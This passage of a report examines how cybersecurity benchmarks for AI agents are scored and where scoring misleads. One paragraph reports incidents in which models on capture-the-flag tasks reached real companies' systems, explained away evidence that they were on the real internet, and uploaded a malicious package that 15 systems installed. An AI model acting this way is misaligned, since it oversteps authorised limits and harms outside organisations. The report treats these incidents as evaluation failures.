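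Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47 on MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. Recalculating the rankings on 5,000 random resamples of the questions hardly affected the large changes in rank, so the chance selection of questions doesn't explain them. The change to a judge model doesn't explain them either, because much of the reordering remained when the same pattern search was applied to both the old and the new responses.

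MMLU's official method uses option probabilities, but the audit's "original" ranking comes from generated text, so the −0.47 doesn't measure how far the official ranking would change.

Changes in rank can also make small differences look important. On CyberMetric, the ten models scored between 1.0% and 96.8% originally, and between 85.2% and 96.2% under the standard settings. Most of the apparent difference in knowledge came from how the answers were collected. When scores are that close, a model can move several places by gaining a few points, and the new order isn't very reliable either. On SecBench, the top three models scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

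### Similar tasks that disagree

CTIBench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of vulnerabilities and name the attackers behind an incident, but they rank the ten models quite differently. The audit compares the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers. Ten models make 45 pairs, so without ties, 0.29 means the tests put 29 pairs in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. For 0.24, the split is 28 to 17.

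Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between AthenaBench and CTIBench to different marking rules, such as whether an attacker's other names count as correct and whether a high score on the severity task is good (AthenaBench) or bad (CTIBench). But the direction of the scale can't change the models' ranking once readers account for it. The two benchmarks also use different questions, and their attacker tasks have only 50 and 100 questions, so chance must play some part.

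This disagreement seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that a single dimension accounts for 95.25% of the variation in the audit's scores. Berriche and colleagues call this dimension the first principal component and interpret it as the models' general strength.

The 95.25% figure mainly shows that some tasks are easy for all the models and others are hard for all of them. It doesn't show that a model that beats another on one task will beat it on the rest, or that security knowledge is a single ability. According to the paper, the scores were arranged in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and each column was rescaled. The calculation then identifies patterns in how scores vary from task to task, and the biggest pattern is that some tasks are hard for every model. Under the standard settings, no model scored above 8.3% on CTIBench's task of extracting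 ATT&CK techniques from a description, and none scored below 78% on SECURE's multiple-choice questions about ATT&CK.

### Limits of the audit

The audit studies reliability (whether a test gives a stable result), not validity (whether the result reflects the skill people care about). A quiz on port numbers could be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of the ability to investigate a break-in.

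Berriche and colleagues name four of their standard settings that others could reasonably dispute: using a judge model to extract answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, giving no credit for naming a related attacker, and using generated text instead of option probabilities. They ran each model only once under the standard settings, so they can't say how much its score would vary between runs. They also switched off the hosting service's content filters for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, which is sensible for measuring knowledge, but ordinary users may see more questions refused.

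The biggest corrections are unlikely to apply to every published score. Most involve a particular fault affecting a particular model, and a careful tester would investigate a score of 0%. Moderate errors, like the 51.55% in Verma's test, are more likely to go unnoticed.

### What a published score should state

Readers often can't check for these faults because the necessary details are missing. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 unspecified. For eight more, the documentation conflicted with the released software, or the software was missing or inconsistent. CyberMetric's paper, for example, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its software sets no temperature. The model Primus-Merged scored 57.2% with the paper's settings and 17.2% with randomness off, as it effectively is in the software.

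Drawing on the audit's recommendations and Verma's, a published score should come with the following details:

- which questions the testers scored, where the answer key came from, and the date of any catalogue it relies on, such as ATT&CK
- the full prompt, including any system instructions, solved examples and chat format
- the exact model version and the date of the run
- the temperature, token limit and stop sequences, whether the model could reason first, and how many responses hit the limit (for interactive tasks, also the limit on turns)
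- whether the score uses option probabilities or generated text, and the extraction program or the judge model and its prompt
- the rules for partial credit and alternative names, and how many answers were unreadable or refused and how they counted
- how the marks were combined, with a margin of error

Testers should also keep the raw responses. If someone later disputes how answers were extracted or marked, testers can redo that step on the same responses without rerunning the model, which may no longer be available.

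## What does an interactive task test that a question does not?

An interactive task tests whether a model can find the evidence for itself. The model has to decide what to look for, write queries that work, recover when they fail and judge when it has enough evidence to answer. A model can do very well on exam questions but much worse at this. GPT-4o got 77 of 80 questions right on CyberMetric but scored only 0.293 out of 1 on ExCyTIn-Bench, Microsoft's test of log investigation. The ExCyTIn-Bench score depends on security knowledge, database skill and how much of the attack other software has already detected.

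### Action, result, next action

In an interactive task, the harness carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns.

Mistakes matter more in an interactive task than in an exam, where a wrong answer doesn't affect the other questions. Suppose an investigation takes five steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole investigation 77%. Real steps aren't independent, but an agent's ability to recover from mistakes still matters a great deal.

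Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. In the phishing case, an agent that misnames a column in the sign-in log gets an error message and can look up the right name. If it searches the wrong hour because the log uses another time zone, it gets an empty result, just as it would if nobody had signed in. The agent also has to decide when to stop, because it is never told to check the devices before submitting a name.

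Microsoft bases its case for ExCyTIn-Bench on these differences. It objects that models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and that tests such as CyberSOCEval give models fixed evidence instead of letting them query logs and move between sources. The second objection is stronger, because scoring can correct for guessing but can't show whether a model would have found the evidence it was given. Microsoft isn't neutral, since it uses the benchmark to improve its own security products and recommends it to buyers of such products.

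### How ExCyTIn-Bench builds a question

Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used for product demonstrations. Each attack copies a real one, such as a 2021 campaign of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays). The shortest lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days. The company's logs fill 57 tables of 8 to 139 columns each, covering activity such as sign-ins, emails and network traffic. An agent normally gets the logs for one attack, which average about 365,000 rows, or 115,000 if the largest attack is excluded.

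Detection software had raised alerts during each attack, and each alert lists the accounts, machines, addresses or files involved, which the researchers call entities. They turned these lists into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with a line from each alert to each of its entities, so two alerts that involve the same account are connected through it. Analysts work in much the same way, going from an alert to an account and then to other alerts.

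The researchers then built each question as follows:

1. They chose two alerts, one as the start and one as the end.
2. They took two entities from the starting alert, preferring those farthest from the end, as background for the question.
3. They took one entity from the end alert, preferring one far from the start, as the answer.
4. A language model wrote the question, and turned the shortest path from the starting alert to the answer into a step-by-step solution.

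In the phishing case, the starting alert might be about the link that Mensah followed, and the end alert about the forwarding rule. The question would describe the link and ask for the outside address that receives the invoices. The path has three lines, which run from the link alert to Mensah's account, then to the forwarding alert, and then to the outside address. Of the 589 test questions, 413 have paths of this length.

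The graphs could yield 7,542 questions, but 4,624 of them would come from one attack, so Wu and colleagues took at most 100 from each attack. The smallest attack supplies only 11. The results only partly support the expectation that longer paths make harder questions. The models' average reward fell from 0.347 on paths with one line to 0.249 with three and 0.237 with five, but rose to 0.328 with seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longest paths have shortcuts missing from the graph, though only 31 questions have seven lines.

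A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one can still earn something for intermediate findings, so an average of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of the answers were right. GPT-4o marks the answers. Wu and colleagues reviewed 163 of its results by hand and found no errors, but the marking rules are lenient. An answer that names two accounts, such as "Mensah or Lindqvist", counts as correct if one of them is right, because the security experts they consulted thought narrowing the search to two was useful.

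### One investigation

In one published run, GPT-4o starts with a sign-in from an anonymous address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024. It has to find the security identifier (SID, a long code Windows uses to identify an account) of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule.

GPT-4o listed the tables and searched the sign-in log for the address and time, but got an error because it had guessed the wrong name for the time column. It looked up the right name, tried again and found nothing. It then searched the whole day instead of the exact second, and found the sign-in and the user's ID.

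GPT-4o then searched two email tables, with another error and two more look-ups of column names, and found the ID of a message sent to that user. A table of alert evidence linked this ID to an alert and also contained the account's SID. GPT-4o submitted the correct SID on its 16th turn.

Of the 15 queries GPT-4o ran before answering, five only looked up the names of tables or columns, two failed and two returned nothing. The reference solution takes two steps, finding the user's ID and using it to find the SID. GPT-4o did most of its extra work because it didn't know what each table held, which a company's own analysts would already know.

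The run also shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound investigation. GPT-4o found an alert about a click on a possibly malicious link, but never found one about an inbox rule. It assumed that the same account was behind the click and the rule because the SID appeared several times, and this turned out to be true. In the phishing case, the same reasoning could have led to Lindqvist, who also followed the link.

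### Security knowledge, database skill and alerts

With a limit of 25 turns, average scores on ExCyTIn-Bench rose quickly, from 0.293 for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5 (both November 2025). According to Microsoft, GPT-5 scored 56.2%, and its performance dropped by nearly 19% at lower reasoning settings. In Microsoft's CTI-REALM, however, the GPT-5 models did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one.

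Newer models probably gained partly by writing better queries. Across the models Wu and colleagues tested, the correlation between reward and the share of queries that succeeded was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This doesn't prove that bad queries caused the low scores, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both querying and reasoning. Giving every model a description of the tables would help separate the two skills. Wu and colleagues decided against it because the tables have around 1,700 columns in total and they consider navigating a database part of the job.

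Some smaller models were also too quick to answer. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano submitted answers often and scored low, while o4-mini scored higher with a relatively low submission rate. The scoring doesn't reward such caution, because an agent that runs out of turns gets zero, no more than for a wrong guess.

The alerts turned out to matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues varied what GPT-4o could search, this time with a limit of 15 turns, and got these average rewards:

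| Contents of the database | Logs for one attack | Logs for all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did best with only alerts, because every answer comes from an alert and the raw logs are mostly a distraction. It did worst with only raw logs, which is closer to investigating an attack that detection software has missed. The standard version therefore largely tests how well an agent follows leads that other software has found. Searching all 44 days lowered the reward only a little when both alerts and raw logs were present. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which often include the time of an event.

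*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate and repair computers after a break-in, also found that agents depended on alerts. They could pick up the problems that alerts exposed but struggled to search the disk on their own.

### Prompts and retries

The same model can get very different scores depending on its instructions and the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared several methods with a limit of 15 turns per attempt:

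| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Advice to start from the alerts | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Three worked examples | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Rules and examples from earlier runs | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Worked examples, best of up to three attempts | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |
| Worked examples, up to three attempts with self-criticism | 0.563 | 0.452 | 0.414 |

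Advice to start from the alerts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.165 to 0.290, which is higher than GPT-4o's score with the basic prompt. GPT-4o mini probably didn't learn any security from a few paragraphs of instructions, so much of its initial low score must have come from not knowing how to approach this particular database.

The largest gains came from retries, but these relied on the answer key. The harness checked each attempt against the key, ran the question again if the agent had failed, and kept the best result. A company investigating a real incident has no answer key to tell it which attempt was right. With ten attempts, even GPT-4o with the basic prompt reached about 0.62, slightly above the single-attempt score of Claude Opus 4.5. Microsoft's remark that GPT-5 had nearly caught up with the best of these methods (56.2% against 56.3%) therefore understates GPT-5's performance,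 since it had only one attempt at each question.

Retries helped GPT-4o less than they would have if its failures were random. If it had a 35.4% chance of solving any given question on each attempt, it would solve 73% of questions within three attempts (1 − 0.646³). The actual reward was 0.563, so it seems to have failed many questions on every attempt. The comparison is approximate because the reward includes partial credit.

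Training on successful runs didn't help either. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 253 of them, leaving out two attacks to test whether any improvement would carry over. The average reward barely changed, and on the two omitted attacks it fell from 0.293 to 0.241 and from 0.364 to 0.091. The larger fall is a difference of only three answers, because that attack had 11 questions. Still, there is no sign that the model learned a general method of investigation.

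### Hunting without a question

An ExCyTIn-Bench question tells the agent that something happened and what kind of thing to look for. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) provides neither hint. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to find the exact times of the malicious events, without being told how many there are. The attacks come from recordings of 106 real procedures. A simulator combined these into longer campaigns and changed the times and names.

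Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events in each ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 did this for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did it for none.

Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, also reports that Opus 4.6 found 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, a much higher figure. Both figures can be right if some tactics produce far more events than others. Suppose an attacker causes two log events while breaking in and 98 while exploring the network. An agent that finds both break-in events and two of the others has found 4% of the events, but its average per tactic is 51%. Neither figure measures how often an agent would have noticed the attack at all, which might take only one event.

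In a larger round of tests with 11 models, the agents could make up to 50 queries per hunt, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Some models stopped making progress before using all 50 because they treated the hunt as finished. An ExCyTIn-Bench agent can stop once it has an answer to the question, but a hunt has no such endpoint, so the agent has to judge whether anything is left to find.

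Simbian sells a product that puts models inside a more elaborate harness, so it has a commercial reason to stress the failures. It says that it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but that figure doesn't come from this benchmark. The low scores are also no longer current. MSSP Alert reports that Simbian also tested Claude Opus 4.7, which did no better than Opus 4.6, but the results don't cover later models, which could do considerably better.

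### Newer models

Newer models do very well when they have questions to guide them. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used Boss of the SOC, a training competition made public in 2017 by Splunk, a log-software company. Agents searched logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company. They got a hint after each wrong answer, and for 23 of the questions they also got the earlier answers they needed.

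Because the competition is old and public, models could have seen its answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues therefore also asked the questions alone, without logs, tools or earlier answers. The results, in per cent of the available points:

| Model | With logs and tools | Question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 50.5 |
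| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 54.9 |

Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without investigating anything, most likely because it remembered some of the answers. Fable 5 scored lower with the logs, but its score is better evidence of investigative skill, unless it knew answers that it didn't give without evidence. Subtracting a model's score without the logs from its score with them wouldn't cleanly measure that skill, because the model might also have been able to find an answer it remembered.

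*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task using the eight ExCyTIn-Bench attacks and 15 other sources. The agent has to reconstruct a whole attack as an ordered list of steps and cite the log entries that support each one. The best of the setups tested, which included GPT-5.5, completed only 39.6% of the 849 steps without a failure along the way.

Their results also show the difference between finding evidence and using it. On long attacks, with nearly all the irrelevant records removed, Llama 4 Scout came across evidence for 91% of the steps but scored 0.18 out of 1 for grouping it into the right steps. GPT-5.5 came across evidence for 94% and scored 0.81. When the database contained more of the original logs, GPT-5.5 fell to 72% and 0.53. Better search alone would therefore have helped Llama little, while GPT-5.5 needed help with both search and grouping. Liu and colleagues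 found that the larger models' main remaining difficulty was putting the evidence in the right order.

### What the format takes for granted

A model's score on an interactive test depends partly on how well the test's tools suit it. Wu and colleagues had to give some reasoning models, including o1-mini, extra instructions because the models struggled with the required format. Chona and colleagues used a simple loop of queries and results, and Simbian itself argues that a better harness would raise the scores. If so, the 3.8% applies to Opus 4.6 in that harness, and a company using the same model with other tools might get quite different results.

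A score can also change while the model's name and tools stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points in Boss of the SOC in one run and 78.8% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues don't know whether the verification, a change in OpenAI's service or something else caused the drop.

An agent needs a large enough budget, but increasing it further may not help. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt raised its Boss of the SOC score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. At the lower limit, it made about 48 tool calls per attempt, compared with six to seven for Opus 4.8. Kassianik and colleagues observe that agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the important clue.

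The test environment should also resemble the real one, but even a good simulation differs from an analyst's normal day. Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench presupposes an attack, so an agent is not penalised for being too suspicious. In a real security operations centre, where most alerts may be false alarms, the same agent could waste a lot of people's time. AuditBench is better in this respect because it includes 15 harmless scenarios.

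Interactive tests also rely on keeping the agent isolated from the outside world, and in 2026 this failed several times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model working on a capture-the-flag challenge gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic at first saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after further analysis concluded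 that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, and the evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions there. Testers need to block outside connections and check the block before a run, because telling a model that it is offline doesn't isolate it.

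## How can scoring reward information gathering and partial progress?

A scoring rule can give marks for intermediate findings as well as for the final answer, so that an agent that nearly solves a case scores higher than one that makes no progress. Deciding what should earn those marks is the hard part. Some benchmarks credit an agent for looking in the right place, some for coming across the right evidence, and some only for including that evidence in its answer, so the same run can score very differently under each rule.

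Pass-or-fail marking ignores all of this. In the phishing case, three agents might be asked for the outside address that receives the company's invoices. The first finds Mensah's account and the forwarding rule but copies the address wrongly. The second investigates Lindqvist and finds nothing. The third never manages to run a query. All three score zero, although the first needs only to check its answer and the third needs help with the database. Microsoft criticizes single overall scores for the same reason: they show that a model failed but not why.

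### Cybench's subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to solve this. It has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, and most were too hard for the models of the time. The researchers therefore broke the challenges into subtasks, which are questions with short answers. The answer to the last question is the flag. The agent gets one question at a time and may submit one answer to each.

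One challenge involves a login page protected by one-time passwords. Its five questions ask which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw in the password check, which piece of code is at fault, what kind of input gets past it, and what the flag is. GPT-4o missed only the second question, so it scored 4/5. But the third question names the very file that GPT-4o had just failed to identify. Subtasks therefore help the agent as well as measuring its progress, which is why Zhang and colleagues also report how many challenges each model solved without them. Some of their results, in per cent:

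| Model | Challenges solved without subtasks | Challenges solved with subtasks | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

Without subtasks, o1-preview solved four of the 40 challenges, three fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it answered the most subtasks correctly. The first two columns barely separate the models, because each model had one attempt and a single challenge changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. The last column separates them much better because it gives models partial credit on challenges they fail.

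Partial credit can't distinguish between models that solve every task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it was given on all ten attempts, and that the benchmark was no longer informative enough for evaluating the strongest models. Anthropic's newer test, on flaws in the Firefox browser, gives 0 for no progress, 0.5 for a crash that the model controls, and 1 for getting the program to run the model's own code.

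A test can give partial credit without giving hints. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from players' published solutions to ten challenges and never showed them to the agent. After each run, an automated pipeline summarised the log and judged which checkpoints the agent had reached. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. Hiding the checkpoints removes the help that Cybench's questions give, but the score then depends on the pipeline assessing a long log correctly.

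### ExCyTIn-Bench's reward rule

Each question in ExCyTIn-Bench, the test of log investigation, has a reference solution whose last step is the answer. Wu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the answer is wrong, they check whether it mentions what the agent should have found at the earlier steps. A finding one step before the end earns 0.4, a finding two steps before the end earns 0.4², and so on. For a solution with *n* steps,

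partial reward = the sum of 0.4^(*n* − *i*) over every earlier step *i* that the answer mentions

With four steps, step 3 is therefore worth 0.4, step 2 is worth 0.16 and step 1 is worth 0.064. Some wrong answers compare as follows:

| Earlier steps mentioned | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.4 + 0.064 = 0.464 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624 |

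Longer solutions offer more steps that can earn credit, but a wrong answer always scores lower than a right one. Even with infinitely many steps, the credit would total 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.667, and any real solution earns less. A single late finding can earn 0.4, which is more than all the earlier ones combined, since 0.4² + 0.4³ + … is only about 0.267.

The scoring rule applies only to the submitted answer. In the phishing case, the steps would be Mensah's account, the forwarding rule and the outside address. An agent that finds the first two but submits only a wrong address scores zero. With an added sentence naming the account and the forwarding rule, it would score 0.4 + 0.16, or 0.56. The standard prompt asks for the final answer and doesn't mention credit for anything else, so an agent has no reason to add that sentence. The reward therefore measures what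 the agent includes in its final answer, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a fine-grained evaluation of the agent's steps.

Judging by the published scores, wrong answers rarely earn any credit. The smallest attack has 11 questions, and 17 of the 19 models have an average reward on it that is a whole number of elevenths, such as 0.364 (4/11) for GPT-4o, so they evidently got no partial credit. The exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.673, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.764. Their totals are about 7.4 and 8.4 out of 11, which is consistent with each getting partial credit for one wrong answer that mentioned the finding just before the end.

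An agent can reach the right answer by any route and earn full marks, as GPT-4o did in the run described earlier. But partial credit counts only the steps in the reference solution, so an agent that tries another sensible route and fails near the end gets nothing for what it found on the way.

### CTI-REALM's five checkpoints

In CTI-REALM, where an agent turns threat reports into a rule that detects an attack, one of the easier tasks asks for a rule that notices when someone schedules a command to run later on a Linux machine. The agent can explore 12 tables of logs and try out queries before it submits a query, the rows that the query returned, and a Sigma rule, which is a detection rule in a format that works across security products. Microsoft awards marks at five checkpoints:

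| Checkpoint | Weight | What earns the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report | 0.125 | Finding a relevant report and explaining its relevance, according to a judge model |
| Techniques | 0.075 | Overlap with the ATT&CK techniques in the answer key (Jaccard index) |
| Log tables | 0.10 | Overlap with the tables in the answer key (Jaccard index) |
| Querying | 0.05 | At least two successful queries |
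| Detection | 0.65 | Query results that match the key (F1), and a good Sigma rule according to a judge model |

Each checkpoint gives a score from 0 to 1, and the total is the weighted sum. An agent that does the first four steps perfectly and then submits a useless rule earns 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.35. An agent that scores zero on those steps but submits a perfect rule earns 0.65. The second case is plausible, since someone who knows an attack well may not need to read a report about it. If all five checkpoints counted equally, the first agent would score 0.8 and the second 0.2.

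The weights also affect the ranking of real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third among the 16 model configurations in Microsoft's original test, but it would come eighth if only detection counted. GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting would rise from fifth to second. The differences are small compared with the margins of error, so neither order is very reliable.

A checkpoint can even make tools look more useful than they are. When Microsoft removed the tools for consulting threat reports, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.150, and Microsoft concluded that the reports are essential for writing good rules. But an agent that can't open a report automatically gets zero at the first checkpoint, which has a weight of 0.125. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.91 there in the main test, so the scoring rule probably accounts for about 0.114 of the drop, or three quarters. For Opus 4.6, the automatic loss was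 about 0.104, more than the whole drop of 0.077, and its detection score hardly changed. The tools did help some of the five models write better rules, notably GPT-5, but much less than the totals suggest.

### What the checkpoints were measuring

In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (October 2026), Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues ran 26 models on the 50 tasks and examined what each checkpoint rewards. Nineteen of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them or soon will be able to. They found that most checkpoints record what an agent did or mentioned along the way, and that even the detection score is a poor guide to whether the rule works.

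For techniques, the scorer searches everything the agent writes, including its reasoning, for the identifiers in the answer key. It ignores any others, so wrong labels aren't penalized and the Jaccard index equals recall. An agent that listed the whole ATT&CK catalogue would get full marks. The task doesn't ask for identifiers, yet an agent that fully understands the attack gets no marks for a technique unless it writes the identifier.

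The table checkpoint has a similar gap. It counts the tables that an agent looks up with two exploration tools, so inspecting all 12 earns full marks for finding the right one. An agent that queries the right table without inspecting it first earns nothing.

The querying checkpoint is a poor measure of whether a model tests its query before submitting it. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on all 50 tasks but passed the checkpoint on only 52% of them, because on the rest it didn't have two different queries that returned rows. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, passed on 78% of tasks but had tested its submission on only 48%.

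This weakens one of Microsoft's conclusions. In the original test, the models' scores differed most on the querying checkpoint, where the Claude models scored 86–92% and GPT-4.1 scored 2%. Written advice from experts didn't raise GPT-5 Mini's 12%, so Microsoft suggested that writing queries is an inherent ability that advice can't supply. That may be true, but a model that needs only one good query would get the same low score.

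The most serious fault is in the detection checkpoint, which carries most of the marks. The scorer checks whether the rows that the agent pasted into its answer fit certain patterns, but it never runs the submitted query. If an attack leaves 50 traces in the logs and the query catches one of them, an agent that pastes in that row gets an F1 of 1. Measured against all 50 traces, the query has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, for an F1 of about 0.04.

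Garg and colleagues therefore wrote replacement metrics that score the submission itself:

- For techniques, judge models compare the ATT&CK tags in the submitted Sigma rule with the answer key.
- For tables, the metric compares the tables that the submitted query reads with those that really contain traces of the attack.
- For querying, the agent must have run its submitted query, or one that selects the same events, and got results.
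- For detection, the researchers run the submitted query and the reference queries in full and compare the events they return. Judge models also grade the Sigma rule against the answer key.

The threat-report checkpoint stayed unchanged because the answer key has no correct answer for it. In 18 of the 50 tasks, two judge models couldn't agree on any report in the collection that describes the attack.

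Some models look quite different under the new metrics. Each cell gives the original score and then the replacement:

| Model | Techniques | Querying | Detection query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 0.49 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.34 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
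| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.37 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.35 → 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.48 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gains the most on detection, so its queries were far better than the rows it pasted in. But the two detection scores don't cover exactly the same tasks, because the new one leaves out 14 tasks where at least one reference query returns no events.

The new metrics also have weaknesses. About one in eight Sigma rules has no ATT&CK tags and so scores zero on techniques, even though tagging is only a convention. The new table score hardly separates the models, since all but one score 0.82 or above. Scoring only the submission also leaves the investigation unmeasured, although checkpoints were originally introduced to measure it.

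Garg and colleagues decided not to combine their metrics into a new total, because any set of weights would be one choice among many and a single total would hide that different models lead at different stages. They suggest giving each stage to the model that does it best, which is worth trying, but they haven't tested it. Each model had one attempt at each task, four models tie for first place on querying, and the best open-weight and best closed models are never more than 0.04 apart.

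### When the agent runs out of messages

CTI-REALM allows 70 messages per task. An agent that uses them all without submitting scores zero at every checkpoint, including those it has already passed. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks and averaged 0.51. With a limit of 250 it never ran out, and its average rose to 0.62. It must have averaged about 0.67 on the 38 tasks it finished under the lower limit, so the published setting understated the ability of a fairly good but slow model.

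The message limit also affects which model ranks first. Kimi-K3 led with a limit of 70 messages, and GLM-5.3-flash led when the limit was relaxed to 300. Both are open-weight models. GLM-5.3-flash's winning score of 0.74 came from a run with a limit of 150, in which the researchers repeated the two unfinished tasks at 300. It scored 0.70 in a run made entirely at 300, which would put it third, so the order of the top models is still uncertain.

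Lost credit may also explain why the Claude models occasionally scored exactly zero on a task when Microsoft repeated its tests, while the lowest score for GPT-5 was 0.24. Microsoft interpreted this as the Claude models taking more risks and either succeeding or failing completely. Running out of messages is a simpler explanation for a total of zero, because an agent whose rule failed would normally still get some marks for the tables it had explored.

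ExCyTIn-Bench is equally strict, giving nothing to an agent that doesn't answer within 25 turns, whatever it has found. Scores climb steeply between five and 15 turns and then level off, but some models benefit more than others from extra turns. o4-mini and GPT-4o score about the same with five turns, but with 25, o4-mini reaches 0.37 and GPT-4o only about 0.3.

A limit is reasonable if the test is meant to measure speed, among other things, since a company under attack has limited time to respond. But the limit doesn't justify erasing earlier marks. A harness could warn the agent when it has one message left, or mark whatever it has produced by then.

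### Looking, finding and reporting

A test can score the investigation and the answer separately. *LEGION* (2026) does this for agents that search noisy logs. It checks the written report for expected conclusions and for the addresses and domains used in the attack. It also measures event recall, the share of attack events that came up at any point during the search. In the phishing case, an agent might retrieve Mensah's foreign sign-in and still blame Lindqvist. It would get credit for the event but not for the conclusion, so its developers would know that it had found the evidence but misinterpreted it.

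Event recall is a weak measure on its own because an agent can retrieve the right event without noticing it. An agent that asks for every sign-in of the day, for example, retrieves the right one along with thousands of others.

*SecRespond*, by contrast, scores only the report. For each problem on its checklist, the agent earns one point for identifying it, one for citing specific evidence such as a log line, and one for attribution. The judge model is instructed not to give credit for things that the agent "probably checked but didn't report." This rule is sensible when other people have to act on the work, because they can't use a discovery that isn't in the report.

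An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating, by repeating the information in the alert. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this alert parroting. They score the verdict, the new findings and the choice of tools separately, and their judge model gives no credit for an investigation without concrete evidence. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and tested their own agent. It recognised 97.1% of real attacks, correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms and made an average of 5.67 new findings per case. The 97.1% would mean little by itself, because an agent that calls everything an attack scores 100%. The number of new findings is better evidence that the agent investigated, though it is hard to tell whether 5.67 is a lot without other agents' results.

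### What a wrong claim should cost

If scoring doesn't penalize wrong claims, a model does best by making every claim it can. ExCyTIn-Bench nearly has this problem. An answer that lists two accounts gets full marks if one is right, and the published rule doesn't limit the length of the list.

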